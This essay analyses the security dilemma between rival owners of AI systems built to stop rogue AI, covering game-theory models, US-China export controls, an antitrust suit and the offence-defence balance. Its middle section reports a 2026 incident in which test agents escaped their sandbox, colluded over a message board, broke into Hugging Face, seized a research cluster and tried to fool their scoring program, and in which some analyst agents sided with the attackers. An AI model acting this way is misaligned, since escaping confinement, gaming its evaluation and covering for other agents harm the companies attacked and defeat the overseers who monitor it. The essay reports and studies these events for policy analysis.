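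Talking can stop doubt from spreading between players, even where no court could enforce a promise. This is surprising, because every player wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound friendly. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which peaceful players and those determined to build both send friendly messages, while players in between, who mainly want to match what the other does, send hostile ones. If both messages are friendly, neither player is one of the in-between players, through whom the doubt would have spread. Peaceful players can then choose not to build, with a small risk that the other player is determined to. If players determined to build are rare enough, talking reduces the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

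There is a small risk that one side will agree to limits it doesn't intend to keep. Hitler did this in 1935, when he signed a naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. Talks between owners of AI systems would help most if nearly all of them really preferred mutual restraint. Baliga and Sjöström note that talking beforehand is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by arming whatever the other does.

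### How owners could build trust

An owner can also act in a way that a dangerous owner would not. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and has modelled how two suspicious states can come to trust each other. In his model, both states choose how to act twice, first when the stakes are limited and again when they are higher, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second.

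Suppose the table above gives the payoffs for the second meeting, and the first meeting is worth half as much. Each owner thinks there is only a one in three chance that the other is peaceful, which is half the probability that restraint would require if they met just once. A dangerous owner has the same payoffs as a peaceful one, except that it prefers arming alone (4) to mutual restraint (3). A peaceful owner then expects a total of 3.33 if it restrains at the first meeting and 3.17 if it arms. A dangerous owner expects 3.17 if it restrains and 3.33 if it arms, so it arms and reveals that it is dangerous. Two peaceful owners can therefore recognise each other after the first meeting and restrain at the second, where the stakes are higher.

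The first step must be neither too large nor too small. With these figures, if the first meeting is worth more than two-thirds as much as the second, peaceful owners are too frightened to hold back. If it is worth less than two-fifths as much, a dangerous owner will also hold back and save its betrayal for later. Kydd's main result is that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at the start, although it must be smaller when there is less trust. Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose unilateral steps to withdraw from Eastern Europe in the late 1980s convinced American leaders that his intentions were peaceful, because an expansionist would not have taken them.

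In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students, who played for small sums of money. A computer assigned them peaceful or hostile preferences and told them how likely a partner was to be peaceful. As Kydd predicted, pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often when the first round was moderately important. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating revealed little about a player's preferences. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 per cent of them, but few players risked cooperating.

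The players were much more cautious than the theory predicts. When the chance of a peaceful partner was one in three, 60 to 80 per cent of pairs of peaceful players ended in conflict, even when the first round was only moderately important. This result is more worrying because Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. But unlike officials, the players could not talk or inspect anything.

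A good first step by an owner of AI would set back a dangerous owner more than a peaceful one. Owner A could tell owner B about some of the software flaws that A's defender would use to enter B's machines. Once B repaired them, A would lose those ways to attack B. If A wanted only to stop rogues, it would also lose some reach against them, but B's repairs would shut rogues out too.

Rendall and colleagues propose that states share their research on AI safety, just as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They expect this to signal cooperative intentions. Sharing the research would make everyone's systems safer, but it is a weak signal in Kydd's sense, because a state that hoped to dominate its rival would also have a reason to share. Rendall and colleagues themselves point out that no state wants its rival to lose control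 of an AI. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) extends this point, arguing that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow down.

### The United States and China

Rendall and colleagues describe the rivalry between the two countries as a potential security dilemma, and give reasons to think that AI makes it worse. Nobody can count AI systems the way they can count planes or missiles, and tests of their abilities are imprecise and often wrong, so each side may reach its own view of who is ahead. If one side has secretly broken into the other's networks, the victim may enter a crisis without knowing how weak it is. A runaway lead could also leave the other side no time to respond. A state that restrains itself may therefore fear that it will have no second chance, which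 makes the 0 in the example look too high.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security, nonetheless argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI systems is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, no outcome is better for either side than mutual restraint, but it does not follow that either should hold back before it knows what the other will do. With the payoffs above, an American official who put the chance of Chinese restraint at one half could agree that mutual restraint was best and still rationally recommend arming.

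Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that this confidence would not depend on trust. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) likewise maintains that states can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, verification could raise *p* above the threshold even between governments that dislike each other. Otherwise, agreeing on the best outcome will not be enough to bring it about.

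The two governments have at least discussed the subject. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' meeting that September. Such talks can have the effect Baliga and Sjöström describe, but only if both governments prefer mutual restraint to gaining a lead.

### Fear, profit and ambition

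The owners may want more than defence. Companies build more capable AI because customers pay for it, and some leaders want their country to be first for the sake of power or prestige. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If motives like these drive the competition, rather than fear, reassurance would not end it. The owners would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and an owner that made itself vulnerable to show goodwill would lose. Jervis also warns against mistaking ambition for fear. British leaders who knew how fear had contributed to the First World War treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, and their policy helped to destroy Europe.

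The objection is right about what reassurance can do, but fear and greed are not so easy to separate. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a few players who will arm regardless are enough to make all the others arm out of fear. A government with purely defensive aims may face a rival whose leaders are ambitious, or might be after the next election or purge. It will then arm out of fear of the rival's ambition.

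Profit can also feed fear. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race against China comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. A company's executives may want subsidies and light regulation, while the officials they persuade are sincerely frightened. Reassurance from China could calm the officials, but the executives would have a reason to play it down.

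One way to tell fear from ambition is to ask what a state would accept. A frightened state should accept parity if it can verify it, while an ambitious one will hold out for a lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down under a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This fits either motive, since a state might refuse second place because it cares about prestige or because it fears what the leader might do to it. The test also fails with officials who feel safe only while their country is ahead, because fear will lead them to hold out for a lead.

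Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such penalties can work even when reassurance cannot. Suppose trade restrictions took 1.5 points from any owner that armed in the prisoner's dilemma where arming alone is worth 5. Arming alone would then be worth 3.5 and mutual arming 0.5, so mutual restraint would again be the best outcome. An owner should then restrain itself if it thinks the other is at least as likely as not to do the same.

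But under anarchy the rivals have to impose the penalties on each other. Jervis thinks coercion is dangerous in the long run if the threatened state can withstand the penalty for refusing, because that state is likely to conclude that the one threatening it is aggressive. A threat meant to curb greed can therefore increase fear. The threat would be less alarming if the United States accepted the same limits, since China could then see what it had to do to make the pressure stop.

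### The export controls of late 2026

China and the United States both tightened their controls on AI technology in the autumn. On 16 October China proposed restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An American rule that came into force on 19 November extends licensing to advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to run chips they could not import.

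The order of the two measures does not show that one caused the other, even though the sequence looks like a spiral. The United States had its own reason to close a gap in its existing controls. The measures also do not reveal a single motive, since a government would restrict chips if it feared Chinese AI or if it wanted to protect its companies' lead. A government that cared only about chip sales would loosen restrictions, and for a time American policy did move that way. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its controls, for instance by allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing.

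How chip restrictions affect China's fears depends on what China would have done with the lost computing power. The restrictions give nobody reach, and they may stop China from building a defender that could threaten America. But hardening needs computing power too. If Chinese organisations have fewer good systems to find and repair flaws, they are more exposed to American defenders, and restraint becomes riskier for them. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable opponent has less reason to act in haste. By the same reasoning, the United States might want China's power grid to be hard to break into. Ideally, a control would slow China's work on reach without slowing its hardening, but both need the same chips.

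### Whether this is an arms race

An arms race takes at least two participants, and China may not be one of them. Rendall and colleagues find no sign in China's public words or conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended acquiring artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues also observe that the two countries do not guard their AI with the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

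The label can also do harm. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is racing, they may decide they must race too, even if American officials took up the idea only because they believed the same about China. In the example, this would lower each side's estimate of *p* even though neither side's aims had changed.

The absence of public statements from China is only weak evidence that it is not racing, because a government racing in secret would also say little. The comparison with the nuclear race was made before China's October proposal and the American rule of November, both of which make the two countries look somewhat more like rivals guarding a strategic technology. Their behaviour is still far from the nuclear case, in part because China's draft does not restrict published research or open-source models.

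Military AI, by contrast, already shows arms race dynamics, according to Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They point to AI that armies have tested in smaller wars and that is now spreading to others, and to knowledge sharing among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Battlefield systems differ from defenders against rogue AI, but the governments that buy them would also have to decide whether to trust a rival's defender.

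Commercial competition in AI could still lead to a security dilemma over AI defenders, even if nobody began it out of fear. A company that trains a better model for its customers usually also makes one that is better at breaking into other people's computers. Its government could gain that ability without having set out to build a weapon. A rival government would then have to respond to what the system could do, even if it knew the company had built it for profit.

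## Whether an arms race would stop the check on rogue AI

Suppose A and B do race, and each ends up with a defender that can enter computers almost anywhere. The next AI system to go rogue would then face two powerful opponents that would not exist if both governments had shown restraint. The race may be disastrous for relations between A and B, but nothing described so far helps the rogue system.

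Critics of balance-of-power optimism often don't explain how an arms race would weaken the check on rogue AI. There are four plausible explanations. Owners in a hurry may cut their safety work, so that more systems go rogue. They may withhold warnings from each other. One owner's action against a rogue system may look like an attack and start a conflict. Or owners may keep their defenders weak to avoid alarming their rivals, although this is a cost of avoiding the race.

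### Cutting safety work

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

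A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. That rarely makes up for a lack of skill if μ is 10, but it is always enough to beat a fully careful team if μ is 0.5.

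Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also makes the team's own AI more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins. With *n* teams, each wins one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or choose complete safety if that figure is above 1. Each team takes less care when there are more teams, because its own carelessness is less likely to affect the outcome.

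The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut it to stay ahead. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With μ at 10 and *e* at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

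The model also assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other and that teams settle into an equilibrium without making agreements. Its most important assumption here is that only the winner builds an AI. If that AI goes wrong, everybody gets 0, because there is no second AI to stop it. The model gives a reason to think that racing teams will cause more accidents, but it isn't evidence that defenders would fail to deal with them, because it assumes that a rogue AI goes unchecked.

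*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, contains differing views on how dangerous a fast race would be. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in one chapter that companies already cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better-organised testing explains some of this change. But companies were still releasing models with faults they could easily have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

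War could add to the pressure. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that armies short of time may deploy systems they cannot fully control, though they call this the most speculative part of their work. Commanders may, however, prefer predictable systems. Owners also have a selfish reason to keep up some safety work, because a defender that ignores orders is no use to them.

Even if a race makes more systems go rogue, it may also make defenders better at stopping them. Training that makes a model better at breaking into computers usually makes it better at spotting intruders too. If ten systems go rogue in a decade and defenders stop 90 per cent of them, one gets through. If a race triples the number of rogues, defenders must stop about 97 per cent to let only one through. That may be possible, but a hurried owner will probably cut corners on its defender as well. A defender with broad access would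 be especially dangerous if it went rogue, and there would be one fewer system to stop it.

### The Hugging Face incident

An owner whose AI has gone rogue has reasons to keep quiet. By warning others, the owner would reveal to rivals that its safeguards failed, and perhaps how it found out, and it may face lawsuits. If owners do keep quiet, rogue AIs will have more time to spread before anyone else looks for them. An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how one company's AI harmed another company, and who told whom about it.

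In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

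OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. In the cases METR saw, agents seeking to falsify their records were trying to trick this program, not people. They were rogue only in a mild sense, and a system that persistently tried to avoid shutdown would be a harder test.

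Hugging Face found the intruders itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI that sorts its security alerts flagged the attack. The company had cut the agents off by 13 July. It reported the incident to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI found out about the break-in after its victim, Hugging Face, did. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents. It linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board the agents had made, or how much it mattered. OpenAI had monitoring that reads its models' reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates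 that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

This gives optimists some support. A defender with a different owner stopped the attack by hardening alone, a week before the rogue agents' owner knew about it. The rogue agents' fellow agents were a much weaker check. Of 533 agents using the message board before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, though a few refused and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

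However, hardening had a limit, because Hugging Face could expel the agents from its own systems but could not shut them down. From 13 to 19 July they carried on inside OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face could not warn OpenAI because it did not know where the agents came from, and OpenAI could not warn Hugging Face because one team's observations never reached the right people. Neither failure had much to do with rivalry, so both would also occur without an arms race.

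Competition also helped Hugging Face work out what the agents had done. Its staff first turned to leading commercial models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack material, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It ran the model on its own machines, so it did not have to trust Z.ai with any of the data.

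Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the idea of using AI to counter rogue AI "came up short" in a real-world test. METR had far too many records to read and used AI agents to analyse them, but the agents sometimes took the attackers' side. One suggested that a colleague had overstated its concern about an attacker's use of stolen credentials, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the other attackers' message board. This is a good reason not to rely on AI investigators without checking their work. But METR was studying the attack weeks after it had ended, so the example is weaker evidence about whether AI can stop an attack, which Hugging Face's AI did.

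After 21 July the two companies investigated together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI also began notifying other services on which its agents had used people's accounts. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details and Alabama's issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost. A company that cared only about the race would not have paused training, though OpenAI did so only after an accident.

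OpenAI was also open with METR, but within limits. It gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but kept the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. METR's staff wrote that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this risk affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. A government investigating its own rogue AI would probably be more secretive than OpenAI, and no foreign prosecutor could subpoena it.

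METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A company that reported a failure would then stand out less.

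### The antitrust suit

Courts can make companies disclose an accident, but they can also make it risky for companies to agree on a slower pace. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said that day that they agreed with him.

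Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies behind them in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that an agreement among the main rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition is illegal, because subscribers get less for their money. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

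Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. If friendly statements can become evidence, lawyers will advise companies to make fewer of them. That would be a loss, because in Baliga and Sjöström's model friendly messages keep a small doubt from growing into an arms race.

The suit is less of an obstacle to warnings, because a company that tells a competitor about a rogue AI has not agreed to build anything more slowly. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together without an exemption. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate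 suggests.

Whether AI companies would need an antitrust exemption to agree on a slowdown is still debated. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should instead treat such an agreement as ordinary safety cooperation. The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an exemption, which it sees as a way for the companies to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Until a court or regulator settles the matter, cautious companies may avoid even conversations that are legal.

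### Warnings between rival states

Unlike companies, governments can cooperate without antitrust approval, but they have more to fear from each other. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during their arms race. They set up a direct communications link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems. The arms race continued, and the Soviet stockpile grew until 1986, when it held about 40,000 warheads.

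A government can keep quiet about an accident merely because it is embarrassing. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet leaders told other countries nothing until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. In the Hugging Face case, too, outsiders detected the problem before the organisation responsible announced it, but the Soviet leaders had known about theirs and OpenAI's had not. Within months of the Chernobyl accident, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

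The two superpowers also had to do less for nuclear safety than A and B might have to do about a rogue AI. A Soviet lock on a Soviet missile made Americans safer without any American having to touch it, and a missile could not copy itself to another country. The Cold War is therefore a good precedent for sharing warnings and methods of hardening, but it gives little reason to think B would let A's defender in.

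### An action mistaken for an attack

B might not believe a warning. Kempkey and colleagues expect that war would make a loss of control harder to notice, trace and stop, although AI monitoring might make it easier to notice. Even in peacetime, Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. Some of the attack had come through accounts that the agents had taken over on other companies' services. If Hugging Face had sent a defender after the source, the defender might have damaged the systems of uninvolved people, who would have had good reason to call this an attack.

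If such a mistake starts a conflict between states, the rogue does not necessarily benefit. Suppose A deletes all the rogue's copies in B within hours and B retaliates a week later. The check has still worked, although the conflict is a separate catastrophe. A rogue escapes only if B expels A's defender before it has deleted every copy, or if the two governments are still fighting when the next rogue appears and use their defenders against each other.

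A common enemy might also bring them together. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the American political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats rather than simply against power. How threatening a state seems depends on its total resources, proximity, ability to attack and apparent intentions. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States against the Soviet Union, even though the United States had more resources.

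By Walt's standards, a rogue AI should unite almost everyone against it once it is strong. It can reach any computer on the internet, it can attack, and nobody can negotiate a share of its victory. But early in an outbreak, when the AI is easiest to stop, it has few resources, while A has an army and B has feared A for decades. B may therefore regard A as the greater threat until it is too late for an alliance to help.

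Something similar happened in August 1939, when Britain and France were negotiating an alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany. The talks stalled because Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory, fearing that they would never leave. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and the Soviet Union, which had by then made a pact with Germany, invaded on 17 September. Poland's fear was reasonable, but it helped to prevent an alliance that might have protected Poland. B would face the same choice about A's defender. Britain and the Soviet Union did become allies in 1941, but only after Germany attacked the Soviet Union too.

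In the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps argues that moving faster could make misunderstandings between states less likely. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. A quick and fairly open transition would shorten this period. AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a move by simulating, for example, the effects of sanctions or a blockade. Governments and companies could keep their own simulators but agree on common ways to test them. Before A sent its defender into B, A could use its simulator to predict how B's leaders would react, and B's leaders could use theirs to work out what A was most likely doing.

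Kreps assumes that governments can observe signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the scale of training, but recognises that a state which is open while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage. But in the Hugging Face incident, the model that did most of the damage was one OpenAI had never meant to release, so an outsider who watched only public releases would not have known about it. Kreps also expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. AI has since advanced far faster than that implies, so the speed Kreps hoped for may arrive without the openness. Governments that rely on AI to interpret a crisis could also get misleading advice, as METR did from its analysts.

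In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about each other's capabilities usually take more risks. Seeing what a rival has may still calm an owner who arms out of fear, but an owner who wants to win may respond by taking more risks. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, however, the race in the model can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

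Misunderstandings between nuclear powers may also be less likely to end in all-out war than Brundage fears. James Fearon argues in the same collection that even a state with a great lead in AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because the rival could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from networks. Leaders would still have strong reasons to hold back. Karl Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that thinks its rival is about to disarm it may strike first even if the rival could never have done so. If A's defender came near B's military networks while hunting a rogue AI, B's government could easily come to believe this.

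### Defenders kept weak

A's government can avoid all this by not giving its defender reach. But if hardening cannot deal with most rogue AIs, withholding reach weakens the check on them.

Critics therefore cannot blame this failure on an arms race. They also cannot say that an owner alarms its rivals with its reach and, at the same time, leaves rogues alone because it lacks reach. They can say that owners lose something whichever they choose, but this is weaker than the claim that a race would stop the check. Whether it defeats the optimists depends on which loss is larger.

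The guardrails that hindered Hugging Face are a small example of how restraint can hurt defenders. Anthropic had limited its models because it feared attackers, not to reassure a rival, but the result was much the same. A capable system was no use to a victim because of what others might have done with it. Hugging Face got around the problem because another developer had released a model with fewer restrictions. If A and B both kept their defenders out of foreign networks and a rogue AI settled on neglected servers in a third country, there might be no other defender to turn to.

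## Whether stronger defences reassure rivals or threaten them

The offence-defence balance determines how much an owner risks by keeping its defender out of foreign networks. If hardening works well, B's defender could do little damage inside A's networks, so A can hold back even if it doesn't fully trust B. If hardening works badly, B might be able to switch off A's power stations, and A will want to be nearly certain it can trust B before holding back.

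### How much trust restraint requires

In the example of two owners, restraining while the other armed gave a payoff of 0, so A should restrain only if it thought B at least two-thirds likely to restrain. If that payoff is *x* instead and the other numbers stay the same, restraint brings A 4*p* + *x*(1 − *p*), where *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B restrains. Arming still brings 2 + *p*, so A should restrain when *p* is at least (2 − *x*)/(3 − *x*).

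| How well A can withstand an armed B | *x* | Lowest *p* at which A restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Badly | 0 | 2/3 |
| Hardly at all | −4 | 6/7 |

A can hold back even if it thinks B will probably arm, provided A is well hardened, but if its hardening is very poor, even a one in five chance that B will arm is too high for A to hold back. If *x* rose to 2, A could hold back without trusting B at all. The table probably understates the effect of hardening, because A would also gain less by arming alone if B were well hardened.

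But a hardened operating system that keeps A's defender out of B's data centres also stops it from reaching a rogue AI that has rented space there.

### Why more effort can favour attack first and defence later

While A spends money and computing power on its defences, B may spend as much on attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask which side gains when both increase their efforts together. They imagine a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is of little use because an attacker will go through the gap, so doubling its length more than doubles its value. France did not extend the Maginot Line's fortifications along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if France and Germany had both spent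 twice as much.

Their example from computing is a program with a fixed number of flaws. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds *k* of them at random. The defender will have missed about (100 − *k*)/100 of the flaws the attacker found, which leaves the attacker with about *k*(100 − *k*)/100 usable flaws.

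| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both mostly helps the attacker. Once each finds more than half of the flaws, the defender closes them faster than the attacker finds new ones. If A and B both improve their AI systems, each may therefore become more exposed to the other for a while, and need more trust to hold back, before both become safer.

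The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If their AI tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers do so all the time, with or without AI. And it assumes that defenders repair flaws as soon as they find them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that power and water systems can run for years on unrepaired software, because operators cannot interrupt the service or the company that wrote it no longer exists. A web browser that updates itself every few weeks may reach the safe end of the table long before a water system does.

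In some contests, the defence never becomes secure, however many weapons both sides add. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. On average, five of ten missiles get through, and fifty of a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that adding interceptors could ever stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Hunting down a rogue AI's copies may be more like missile defence than like repairing software. A copy could run in far more places than one program has flaws, and a single missed copy can make more.

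### What AI has done to the balance so far

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which reviewed evidence from before December 2025, concluded that it was still uncertain whether AI would benefit attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. It also found no reports of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish without human help, though the Hugging Face incident soon put that finding out of date.

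There are good reasons to expect attackers to gain more than defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the usual ones: a single working attack is enough, repairs are slow in places such as hospitals, and attackers can fail many times with little consequence, while defenders have to keep services running. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that AI makes it worthwhile to attack obscure systems that once took too much manual work. Attackers can also hide a new flaw inside what looks like a helpful repair. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research in which this cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated checks caught only around 62 per cent of attempts.

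Test results are less gloomy. *Cybersecurity AI* set AI agents against each other and found no statistically significant difference between their success at breaking in and at defending, when a defence counted as successful only if the service stayed available. In a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61 per cent, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Repairing 61 per cent puts a defender past the halfway point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, although planted flaws may be easier to find than others.

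The best real-world evidence comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and write working attacks with little human guidance. Anthropic's terms exclude companies in China and Russia. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to companies without access, and repaired them as quickly as before. Attackers had been exploiting 1.4 per cent of these companies' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by about two-thirds.

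This is less of a success than it sounds, because attackers exploited as many flaws as before. If a company discloses three times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share exploited falls by two-thirds. The study shows that defenders repaired many flaws before anyone was known to have exploited them, and that disclosing them did not set off a wave of attacks. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the repairs.

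It matters a great deal for the security dilemma that only one side had the model. Suppose A hardens its networks until its payoff for restraining alone rises to 1.5, but also gets better at finding flaws in B's software, so that B's payoff for restraining alone falls to −4. A would now restrain even if it thought B had only a one in three chance of doing so, but B would need to be 86 per cent sure that A would restrain. If B arms as a result, A does better by arming too, since 2 is more than 1.5. A's safer networks would not prevent the arms race, because they don't make B any safer.

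Some of the protection does cross borders. When Apple repairs a flaw, its customers in Beijing can install the repair too. Mosk also found that outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, moved their efforts away from the companies that had access and towards other companies' code. But B's government cannot count on these side effects. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defences, and that this access can be lost. Even an ally might therefore want its own defender.

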